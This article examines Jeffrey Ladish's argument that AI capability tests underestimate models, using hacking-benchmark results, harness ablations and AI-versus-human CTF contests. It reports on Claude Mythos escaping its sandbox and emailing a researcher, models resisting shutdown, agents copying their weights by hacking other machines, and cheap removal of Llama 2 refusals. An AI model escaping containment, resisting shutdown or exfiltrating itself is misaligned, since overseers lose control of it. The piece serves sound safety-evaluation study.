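# Jeffrey Ladish's argument that AI evaluations underestimate what models can do

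## What does Jeffrey Ladish say is wrong with tests of AI capabilities?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers, governments and independent groups run these tests mostly to look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a weapon. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether a company should release it. Jeffrey Ladish, executive director of the nonprofit Palisade Research, argues that these tests measure a model together with the prompts and software that the testers gave it. If the testers chose poor prompts or built poor software, a low score may reflect their work more than the model's limits.

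Ladish came to the subject from computer security. He says he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, through a consultancy called Gordian. Palisade studies the offensive abilities of current AI systems, such as hacking and deception, to understand how people might lose control of them.

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which solving a puzzle reveals a hidden string, the flag. Suppose the flag is hidden among unreadable bytes in an image file. A language model by itself only produces text. It may name the right command for extracting readable text from the file, but nobody runs the command, and the model scores zero. The same model gets full marks when it is put in a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns (Ladish and many others call it scaffolding). The harness runs the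 command and returns the output, and the model picks out the flag. A model that takes actions and sees their results in this way is an agent.

Elicitation means getting a model from the first of those scores to the second. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists several methods: prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of it criticise one another. The institute points to research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Testers who skip this work under-elicit the model, which means they see less than it can do.

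### The argument from the 2024 interview

Ladish gave the fullest statement of the argument on 30 April 2024, in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said that testers measure "how capable is this model combined with this programmatic scaffolding", and sometimes combined with other models too, although people describe evaluations as attempts to find out how capable the model is. He added that nobody necessarily knows how much the scaffolding matters, but he thought the effect was at least fairly large.

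It is hard to dispute that a score depends on both the model and its harness, but how much the harness matters is an open question, and Ladish gave examples rather than measurements. Filan asked what Palisade could show to someone who already used ChatGPT a good deal. "At some level, no", Ladish answered, meaning that such a person would already have seen much of what the model can do. But good prompting is hard, and most users never connect a model to other tools. Someone can role-play a phone call with a chatbot and judge how well it extracts information. If the same model is connected to software that clones a voice and calls a chosen target, the core dialogue stays the same, but the system can do much more.

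Ladish used phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money, as an example of a task where a model's performance depends on the prompt. "If you're really good at prompting, it's very good at phishing", he said of the models of the day, but with poor prompting they were only okay. He said this was because developers had trained the models to write in a recognisable house style, which an unskilled user would not get them to drop. He guessed that a well-prompted model in a suitable harness could write a single phishing email about as well as a decent human, but called this a hypothesis that Palisade was still trying to test. A tester who typed in one plain request would have seen worse phishing emails and might have underestimated what the model could do.

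Ladish's other main example was a system Palisade had built to hire people through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. It got one worker to fill balloons and deliver them to an address, and another to buy and deliver greeting cards. The system needed a lot of software written specially for Taskrabbit. Ladish expected later models to need far less of it, and thought a user might simply tell a model to hire someone. So getting the most out of a current model, with whatever scaffolding that takes, gives a preview of what later models may do with little help.

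He saw an early sign of this in one component, a browser extension called Taxy AI that uses GPT-4 to click buttons and fill in forms. Palisade could have written code for each form by hand, but GPT-4 with a little scaffolding could handle web pages in general. Ladish was fairly sure that the older GPT-3.5 would do much worse in the same extension, but said he had not tried it. The claim that scaffolding becomes less necessary therefore rested, in 2024, on one working system and an untested comparison. It also differs in kind from the rest of the argument. Poor prompting hides what the tested model can already do, whereas the Taskrabbit example is about models that do not exist yet, and even a perfect test of today's model could be a bad guide to those.

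Refusals can also make a model's score misleadingly low, although Ladish did not present them as part of this argument. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2-Chat, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests, and Ladish and several colleagues removed most of the refusals with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training. The refusals went away even on topics that the new training data never mentioned. Ladish explained that safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A tester who counts a refusal as a failure is therefore measuring the model's willingness rather than its ability. However, elicitation can only bring out abilities that a model already has. Ladish said the altered model would answer anything but was "just not that smart", so it was not much help for many of the harmful tasks.

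### Lower and upper bounds

What follows for a low score is easiest to see in symbols. Write S(m, h) for the score of model m in setup h, where h covers the harness, the prompts, any extra training and the number of tries. The model's ability on the test, A(m), is the best score that any feasible setup would produce:

A(m) = max S(m, h), taken over all feasible h.

Testers try one setup or a handful. Any score they get is a lower bound on the model's ability, S(m, h) ≤ A(m), and a low score is a weak lower bound. A model that scores 40% can solve at least 40% of the tasks, but the test doesn't show whether a better setup would raise the score to 45% or 90%.

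This conclusion is an inference from Ladish's premises, and he does not put it in these terms. Barnett and Thiergart do in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability, and they think it "extremely likely" that current ones overlook important threats or fail to bring out the models' full abilities.

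A model's score can vary widely with the number of attempts it gets. Researchers often count a task as solved if any of k fresh attempts succeeds, which they write as @k. If a model solves a task one time in five and its attempts are independent, it scores 20% @1, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, so it scores about 89% @10. In a 2025 interview, Ladish pointed out that a hacker loses little when an AI agent makes mistakes, since most attempts can fail as long as one gets in. A defender whose agent crashes the company network while patching it has a real problem. The score over many attempts is therefore often more relevant for judging the danger of an attack.

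People who want reassurance from a test need an upper limit on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a way to produce such a limit, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment. Testers choose the measure, build a similar task, push the model as hard as they can on it and extrapolate to real use. The limit holds only if nobody outside can push the model harder than the testers did.

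How good the elicitation has to be depends on who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so a lone amateur has fewer feasible setups than an intelligence service. Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and observe that once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators. Still, if several skilled teams spend months on a model and all get similarly low scores, a large hidden ability becomes less likely, though no single result rules it out.

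Ladish still saw value in evaluations. When Filan said it would be nice to have a metric with a danger line, Ladish said he liked the idea and praised the people who were making AI risk easier to measure. He also wanted tests of how well developers understand their own systems. He would have accepted a crude test in which failing to answer a set of questions proves a lack of understanding, even if answering them proves little.

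### When a high score overstates ability

A lower bound on test scores applies only to test scores. In 2025 Ladish gave an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which Cognitive Revolution reissued as *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*. He mentioned that OpenAI's model o3 had done better than 99.8% of competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site that Palisade screened job applicants with. The host, Gus Docker, asked why Palisade could not hire the AI.

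Ladish answered that contest problems are short. He cited work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which models of the time beat human experts on research tasks of one to four hours but did worse on tasks that would take an engineer days. Training explains part of the gap. If a model's actions at steps 7 and 13 of a fifty-step job decide whether step 50 succeeds, identifying during training which steps deserve the credit is much harder than marking the answer to a contest problem. Ladish expected the gap to close, reasoning that people learn to manage projects lasting decades without having practised on one.

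So a benchmark can both understate and overstate a model's ability. The score may be lower than the model could achieve on those tasks, and the tasks may be much easier than the work they stand for. Ladish's advice to sceptics in the same interview addressed only the first problem. He told them to look at the most impressive things a model can do, because otherwise it is hard to tell a fairly smart system from a very smart one. That is a sensible way to find out whether an ability exists, but a poor way to learn how reliably a model will do a week's work.

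### Self-replication and the Mythos escape

Dated public statements by Ladish about elicitation itself are hard to find, and none after the 2024 interview is as explicit. The closest is Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post of 18 December 2025 that Ladish co-wrote. It reports that simple agents solved most of a standard hacking benchmark, "far exceeding prior estimates". The benchmark was InterCode-CTF, and the agents scored 95%.

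In mid-2026 Ladish described a newer experiment to Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. Palisade tested whether a model could copy itself onto other computers by hacking them. Ladish called this entirely "a capability test, not a propensity test", since the researchers told the model to do it and did not test whether it would do so on its own. Earlier studies of self-replication had usually given the model a login key to the next machine, which tests whether it can do a system administrator's job. Palisade gave the model only a network address. It had to find out what was running there, find a weakness, break in, copy its weights, get the copy working and move on to the next machine.

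Ladish said that open-weight Qwen models from China managed this a decent share of the time, and that stronger closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better. The closed models copied Qwen's weights because Palisade did not have the closed models' weights. He thought the open models could not have done it at all a year before. This fits his 2024 expectation that models would need less guidance over time, although it does not separate the effect of scaffolding from general improvement in the models. The test was also easier than real conditions because the target machines had known vulnerabilities and the Qwen models did not have to search the internet for the rare computers with chips good enough to run them.

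In the same conversation, Ladish considered whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could steal its own weights. Anthropic had reported that Mythos broke out of the closed environment in which it was running and emailed a researcher, Sam Bowman, which Ladish had expected to be a couple of years away. Anthropic had not reported that Mythos could steal its weights, but Ladish did not know how far the testers had told it to try. He guessed that the theft would be significantly harder and that models probably couldn't do it yet, "although I don't know". As with low scores, he treated the missing result as weak evidence of inability, but he still reached a view by judging how difficult the theft would be.

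### Palisade's interest in high scores

Palisade Research is not neutral, and it has a motive to look for high scores and pass over unremarkable ones. It warns the public and politicians about losing control of AI, and Labenz introduced its recent studies as part of the "scary demos category". In its December 2025 appeal for donations, it listed press coverage and citations in Congress among its achievements.

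A tester's motive matters less than it may seem when the claim is that a model can do something. Elicitation is a search for the best score, and a tester who wants a high score will search hard. If the model did produce the flag, the result is valid regardless of what the tester wanted. Motive can do more harm by influencing the choice of benchmark, the number of attempts allowed, and the inference from a solved puzzle to a real danger.

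Palisade responds to such doubts by publishing its materials. Labenz credited it with releasing the raw traces of its experiments, the step-by-step records of what each model did, and the Cognitive Revolution episode links to a code repository for the self-replication study. After Palisade reported that some models resist being shut down, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his team investigated and favoured a milder explanation, that the models had received conflicting instructions. Ladish accepted part of the criticism but said that Palisade had then run the critics' own, clearer prompts and some models still resisted. Open records allow this kind of argument, but they don't show which experiments Palisade chose not to run.

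## How much did simple changes raise the score on InterCode-CTF?

Palisade's most direct evidence of under-elicitation comes from InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 hacking puzzles written for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent solved 95% of the puzzles it was given, nine months after Google DeepMind had reported 29%. Ladish was not one of the paper's four authors. Models of 2024 had already saturated the benchmark, meaning that almost no puzzles remained to separate a good agent from a better one. The result still matters because the team ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a poor harness and a good one, and its score rose from 31% to 93%.

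### The benchmark and its early scores

The puzzles come from picoCTF, a popular security competition for schools. In 2023, *Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, turned 100 of them into a test for AI agents. Two of the authors solved each puzzle by hand, copied its files into a sealed Linux environment, and solved it again there to make sure an agent could do it. This took 3.5 minutes per puzzle on average. A third of the puzzles test general computer skills. Most of the others involve reverse engineering (working out what a program does), cryptography or forensics.

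In one forensics puzzle, the agent gets a compressed copy of a disk and the name of a file somewhere on it. GPT-4 unpacked the copy, listed its partitions, searched the right one for the file name and printed the file, which contained the flag. Each command depended on the output of the one before.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles when limited to ten turns on each. It found each of the 40 flags within about four turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small adjustments. Yang and colleagues concluded that language agents could not do multi-step security tasks "out-of-the-box", and suggested that more tools might help.

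Two other teams published scores before Palisade did. Turtayev and colleagues report that DeepMind's Mary Phuong and colleagues solved 24 of 81 puzzles with Gemini 1.0, and that Talor Abramovich and colleagues solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an elaborate harness with interactive tools. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA among the studies that did not use repeated attempts.

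| Team | Model | Attempts per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 of 100 (40.0%) |
| DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | not given by Palisade | 24 of 81 (29.6%) |
| EnIGMA, September 2024 | not given by Palisade | 1 | 72 of 100 (72.0%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 81 of 85 (95.3%) |

### What Palisade changed

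Palisade started from a harness modelled on the original. It allowed ten commands per puzzle, showed the model only its last five commands and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. In the logs, agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it.

The team gave the model its full history and raised the cap on each result to 3,500 characters. They installed the tools and Python packages the model had been trying to use. They also switched on structured output, an OpenAI feature that keeps a model's answers in a fixed format, so the harness could reliably pick out the command or flag.

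The team then switched the agent to ReAct (short for reasoning and action), a method in which the model writes down a thought about what it has just seen before it chooses each command. The first ReAct version had ten turns and solved 83% of the puzzles. The final version had 30 turns and five attempts at each puzzle, starting afresh each time. It also had a planning step before the twelfth turn, which used o1-preview, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning.

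None of these techniques was new. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the underlying test framework, had already reported results for ReAct on other tasks with GPT-3.5. ReAct raised the success rate on database queries from 47% to 59% but lowered it on command-line tasks from 47% to 21%, so a tester could not have known in advance that it would suit the hacking puzzles. Palisade also tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the agent generates five possible commands at each step and pursues the two most promising, but it did no better than ReAct with planning.

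The individual changes were easy to make, but most of the work went into finding out which ones helped. The paper says that testers may unlock abilities "with little engineering", while Palisade Research says in its online summary that elicitation took significant effort in this case. The score climbed over several weeks of work.

### The same model in both harnesses

The cleanest comparison keeps GPT-4o as the main model. In the old harness, it solved 26 of 85 puzzles with one attempt and 43 with ten. In the new harness, with five attempts, it solved 79 when GPT-4o also did the planning and 81 when o1-preview did the planning instead.

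Repeated attempts added 17 puzzles, and the new harness added another 36, even though the agent had half as many attempts with it. With equal numbers of attempts, the harness would probably have added slightly more. Overall, the score tripled without any change to the model.

The old harness may have been an unusually bad fit for GPT-4o. The older GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles in it with one attempt and 53 with ten, well ahead of GPT-4o both times. The same final result would have looked like a smaller jump if measured from GPT-4's scores. There is no natural baseline for measuring under-elicitation, so the size of the gap always depends on how poor the first test was.

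Palisade also improved its harness on the same 85 puzzles it used for the final score. GPT-4o solved those puzzles, but an agent tuned on them may do less well on unfamiliar puzzles of the same difficulty. The effect may be small, since most of the changes were general, such as longer memory and standard tools. Palisade could have measured it by testing the agent on held-back puzzles.

To see which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues took the best agent and altered one thing at a time, a procedure called ablation.

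| Change to the best agent | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra tools installed | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Structured output mattered more than any other feature of the harness, which fits the suspicion that GPT-4o had trouble with the old format. The smaller differences may be noise, because the table gives only one count for each change, and the team had noticed that an agent could solve a puzzle in one run and fail it in the next with identical settings.

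The losses also add up to only part of the gain. Removing the planning step, the tools, the long timeout, the extra turns and the structured output lowers the score by 21 puzzles if each loss is counted separately, but the best agent solved 38 more puzzles than the old harness with ten attempts. ReAct itself and the fuller history stayed in place during the ablations, and Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement. Some features may also make up for the loss of others.

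In the last row, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, solved 71 puzzles in the new harness with o1-preview still planning. GPT-4o solved 43 in the old harness with twice as many attempts. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews later benchmarks and describes the same pattern, in which putting a model in an agent harness raised scores more than moving to the next generation of models did.

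### Why the jump from 29% to 95% is a poor measure

Palisade's abstract compares its 95% with DeepMind's 29%, but the results differ in more than elicitation. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 and Palisade used only OpenAI models, so these figures don't show how Gemini would have done in Palisade's better harness. Palisade also counted the best of five attempts.

The two teams did not use the same puzzles either. Palisade dropped 15 of the 100. Twelve relied on internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. These are reasonable grounds for exclusion, but if all 15 count as failures, the score is 81%. DeepMind dropped more. It reported a total of 81 puzzles, although the exclusions Palisade attributes to it would leave 78.

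The choice of puzzles matters most in the comparison with EnIGMA, which solved 72 out of 100. EnIGMA's score on the remaining 85 would be 85% if it had solved none of the 15 puzzles Palisade dropped, and 67% if it had solved all of them. The gap between the two agents on the same puzzles is therefore between 10 and 28 percentage points, and Palisade had five attempts to EnIGMA's one. The uncertain gap and the extra attempts weaken the support for the paper's claim that a plain agent beats an elaborate one.

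Scores by category can mislead in the same way. Palisade reports in its online summary that the agent solved 100% of the binary exploitation puzzles, which require making a running program misbehave. That score is based on one puzzle, because Palisade kept only one of the four in the original benchmark.

Even so, the headline gap of 66 percentage points is less misleading than the way it was calculated suggests, because GPT-4o gained 62 points on a fixed set of puzzles.

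### When repeated attempts are a fair model of an attacker

Part of GPT-4o's gain came from extra attempts, and whether those should count depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if an attacker can start again after every failure, as with a program or a list of scrambled passwords copied onto the attacker's own machine. A score over many attempts is appropriate for these targets. A login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses is stateful, because it keeps a record of what the attacker has done. For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one.

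The attacker must also be able to recognise success. This is usually easy in hacking, because the attacker can see whether they got in. But someone who asks a model for ten versions of a chemical procedure may have no safe way to find the one that works.

InterCode-CTF is mostly a test of the first kind. The agent works on files in a container that the testers reset between attempts, and it learns at once whether a flag is right. Five attempts are a reasonable number to allow an attacker with a stolen file, though probably too few. They are too many for an attacker who needs to get into one particular closely monitored network. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand similar companies is somewhere in between, because they can start over with each company.

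Wei and colleagues also measured how much an attacker with modest resources could improve an agent. They tested an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 InterCode puzzles held back from development, and it solved 58% in a single attempt. Using one H100, a high-end AI chip, for eight hours at a cost of less than $36, they raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 80%. The best method, having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, beat simply trying again, so even a score over many attempts can be too low. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts and turns until the score levels off, and show that it has.

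Attackers have to prepare in advance when a target is stateful, meaning that it keeps the effects of earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and its results on unseen puzzles improved. Training for longer made its answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts.

### Did the models remember the answers?

The picoCTF puzzles had been public for years, so a model might have seen the flags during training. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent running on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted flags from unrelated puzzles. In another case, an agent working on one puzzle used a different puzzle's web address and found that puzzle's flag there.

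The researchers tested whether the benchmark was in the training data by telling the agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles. It got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which the researchers saw as a sign that those puzzles were easy, and the other two took longer. The researchers could not confirm that the whole benchmark was in the training data, but thought part of it probably was. They suggested this might explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini, and still believed that the gains from better elicitation were real.

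The figures support the second point. Even if GPT-4o got all nine answers from memory, it would still have solved at least 70 of the other 76 puzzles, or 92%. It also had the same memory in the old harness, where it solved 26. However, the check only detects flags that a model can produce on request. It would miss a model that remembers how someone else solved a puzzle, and a better harness might help the model use what it remembers.

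A later paper, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), examined the records of 1,435 runs by six leading models on InterCode-CTF and three other benchmarks. Human reviewers attributed only nine of the 1,056 recovered flags to memory. But on InterCode-CTF, the typical model had demonstrably exploited a weakness in only 64% of the cases where it found a flag. In most of the other cases, it found the flag without any visible attack. That may be what the designer intended for an easy puzzle about finding text in a file, but it means a high score on this benchmark partly reflects competent use of a computer.

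The six models found flags in a median of 79% of their InterCode-CTF runs, less than Palisade's agent had managed with models two years older. Milner and colleagues gave them roughly one attempt per puzzle and a budget of $3, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline in ability.

### Project Naptime

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of security tests with a discouraging result. Two months later, a team at Google got much higher scores on some of the tests by using a better harness. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade wrote that they wanted to improve on DeepMind's result in the same way.

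In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave models short programs with a planted flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. One set of tests involved buffer overflows, in which an input too long for its allotted space overwrites a neighbouring value in memory. Most models scored zero on these. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence.

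Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Their harness, Naptime, gave it a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps. They reported that scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on advanced memory corruption, a second set in which the model has to crash the program.

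The first comparison holds up well. Both teams used GPT-4 Turbo, and the harness accounted for most of the improvement. The second comparison is weaker. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's version, so the 24% is not its score. Glazunov and Brand also added a tool that detects crashes more reliably. That tool alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt to 32%. They then found that many of the programs had an unintended easy solution, and ran the tests again without it. Their results for GPT-4 Turbo, as fractions of the full score, were as follows.

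| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, with crash detector | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, without the easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the corrected memory tests, the harness added only six points with one attempt and 23 with twenty. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, scoring 0.19 on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, both over twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complicated set of tools. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, another of the weaker models, went from 0.26 to 0.72 when they added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

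Naptime supports Palisade's finding with a different benchmark and a team that had no evident interest in raising alarm. It also shows how much the size of the effect varies between tests and models. Glazunov and Brand, who did not conclude that the models were dangerous, wrote that the tools needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work, because much of that work is finding the right place to look in a large system, while the test programs were short and always contained a bug.

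### After saturation

Turtayev and colleagues recommended that researchers move on to harder benchmarks, and Palisade later entered AI agents in live competitions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) leaves out high-school hacking challenges because they had become too easy to provide useful information about risk. For the harder challenges that remained, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, and still said its results were probably lower bounds.

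Harder puzzles have since become solvable with AI too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people had eight hours and August 2025 models as chatbots. Even those with a technical background found the more difficult challenges very hard. With newer AI agents, people without any security expertise can solve all of them. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses InterCode-CTF to test language models small enough to run on a local machine.

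## What did hacking competitions between AI agents and humans show?

In March 2025, Palisade ran AI tracks at two live hacking competitions, where outside teams could enter agents against human players. Petrov and Volkov, who both worked at Palisade, reported the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). Ladish is not an author. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges at the first event, and the best agent at the second solved 20 of 62.

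The events also tested what the paper calls elicitation bounties. An organiser publishes the tasks, offers prize money and lets outsiders compete to get the most out of AI, instead of relying on one team's prompts and tools. In the notation used earlier, each new team adds setups h to the search, so the best score can rise but not fall. Live contests also use new challenges, so memorised answers are much less of a worry than on InterCode-CTF, and they show how people do on the same tasks.

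### AI vs. Humans

Palisade organised the first event, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking challenges. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, for a prize pool of $7,500. To make entry easy for AI teams, the organisers chose challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine. They tried to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half, based on how Palisade's ReAct agent had done on similar older tasks.

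| Agent | Entered by | Solved, of 20 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a Spanish company | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | a frontier AI lab | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | an individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | an individual | 14 | 65 |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 |

Palisade's forecast was much too low, although it had published its paper on under-elicitation only three months earlier. Even the ReAct agent that the organisers had used to set the difficulty solved 70% of the challenges.

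According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI missed one and came 20th, because ties went to the faster team and it was the fastest of those that solved 19. In the December 2025 appeal for donations that Ladish co-wrote, Palisade Research said the agents "matched top human teams". That claim is fair for speed, but the top human teams also solved the last challenge.

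CAI ranked 20th, which is in the top 5.0% of the 403 registered teams, as the paper's abstract reports, but only in the top 12.7% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. Registered teams are a poor comparison group because some may never have opened a challenge. But counting only teams that solved a challenge leaves out those that tried and failed, so the fairest figure is somewhere between the two.

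Small accidents also affected the rankings. FCT was almost certainly the entry from Anthropic, which reports the same rank and score for Claude. The researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

Hack The Box and Anthropic both count eight AI teams, whereas Palisade lists seven agents from six teams. Palisade also describes the agents as fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) say in *CAI* that their agent, also called CAI, was "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

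### Cyber Apocalypse

A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day Hack The Box competition with 62 challenges and a much larger field. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Of Palisade's three agents, Claude Code solved five, one built on the coding assistant Aider solved three, and the ReAct agent solved two.

Rank 859 is in the top 10.6% of the 8,129 registered teams, which Petrov and Volkov round to 10%, and in the top 21.5% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. They include more than 4,000 teams that solved nothing when they write that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans.

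Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 95% of the challenges at the first event but only 8% at the second. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The agent solved five challenges, which is still only 24% of the roughly 21 within its reach. The harness explains much of the drop, but the remaining challenges must also have been harder or less suited to the agent. Someone who saw only Palisade's entries would have concluded that AI could solve about one challenge in twelve, when another team's agent could solve almost one in three.

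CAI's result may also be too low. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they switched their agents off after three hours, when the agents were in 22nd place with 30 of the 77 flags (some challenges had several). The human teams had days to overtake them.

It is unclear how much more CAI would have solved. At an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb in June 2025, Anthropic's Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. If CAI had levelled off too, its early rank would mostly have reflected speed. But a few more solves could still have moved it up many places.

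### Did crowdsourcing find more than Palisade could?

Petrov and Volkov say the first event "highlights the power of crowdsourcing". However, every AI team failed on the same challenge, so the outside teams solved nothing that Palisade's own Claude Code agent had not. Palisade had only prompted Anthropic's standard coding assistant to solve CTF challenges, while CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness and finished one place higher. Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours and also solved 19 challenges. The contest was too easy to show what the extra work had achieved.

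Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for crowdsourcing, because CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. But CAI was the only outside AI team there.

Palisade had also struggled to recruit entrants for the first event. It invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity, but none joined and most did not reply. It invited three research groups and two frontier labs, and one of each accepted. The other outside entrants, including CAI, had approached Palisade themselves.

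The prize money did not cover the cost of the work, either. CAI won $750, or $1.50 for each hour spent on its harness. The test was cheap for Palisade because Alias Robotics had already built the tool for its own purposes. A bounty of that size would probably reveal much less in a field without existing tools and enthusiasts.

A later contest, Hack The Box's NeuroGrid in November 2025, attracted many more AI teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports 120 active AI teams and 958 active human teams. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by CAI's developers, reports that CAI won the AI side with 41 of 45 flags, and *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) gives the prize as $50,000. The larger prize may have attracted more teams, though agents had also become easier to build by then.

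NeuroGrid is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because people supervised the agents. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

### What a one-hour time horizon means

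Petrov and Volkov used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR had introduced the measure for software tasks. Researchers record how long each task takes people and whether the AI solved it, then fit a curve of this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the AI's chance of solving a task that takes humans time t, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

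The estimated horizon was about one hour. According to the paper's abstract, agents can "reliably" solve challenges of that length, but "reliably" is too strong a word for a 50% success rate. If b were 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would fail a quarter of 20-minute tasks.

The result also depends on which humans are timed. The abstract refers to a median human participant, but the main graph uses the top 1% of human teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives the value on that graph as 78 minutes. Anyone could enter, so participants ranged from casual players to professionals. If the chosen experts solved every task twice as fast, the same AI's horizon would halve. Petrov and Volkov tried different cut-offs and found that the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude, though they could still differ several-fold.

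Hack The Box measures time from when a participant first opens a challenge until they submit the flag. Breaks and time spent on other challenges can therefore make a task look longer than it is, which would raise the estimated horizon. But CAI, by far the best agent, ran for only three hours, which would lower the estimate.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since used a stricter threshold of 80%. In its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from later in 2025, has a horizon of only 16 minutes at that threshold. The institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and used a simple harness, and says both choices understate what models can do. By spring 2026, even this restricted test was too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an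 expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 2026 estimate by the firm Lyptus Research. The estimate gives Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex a horizon of about three hours at the 50% threshold, measured against professional security experts. Palisade used different tasks and people, so the rise from one hour to three does not measure progress.

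### Better models or better elicitation?

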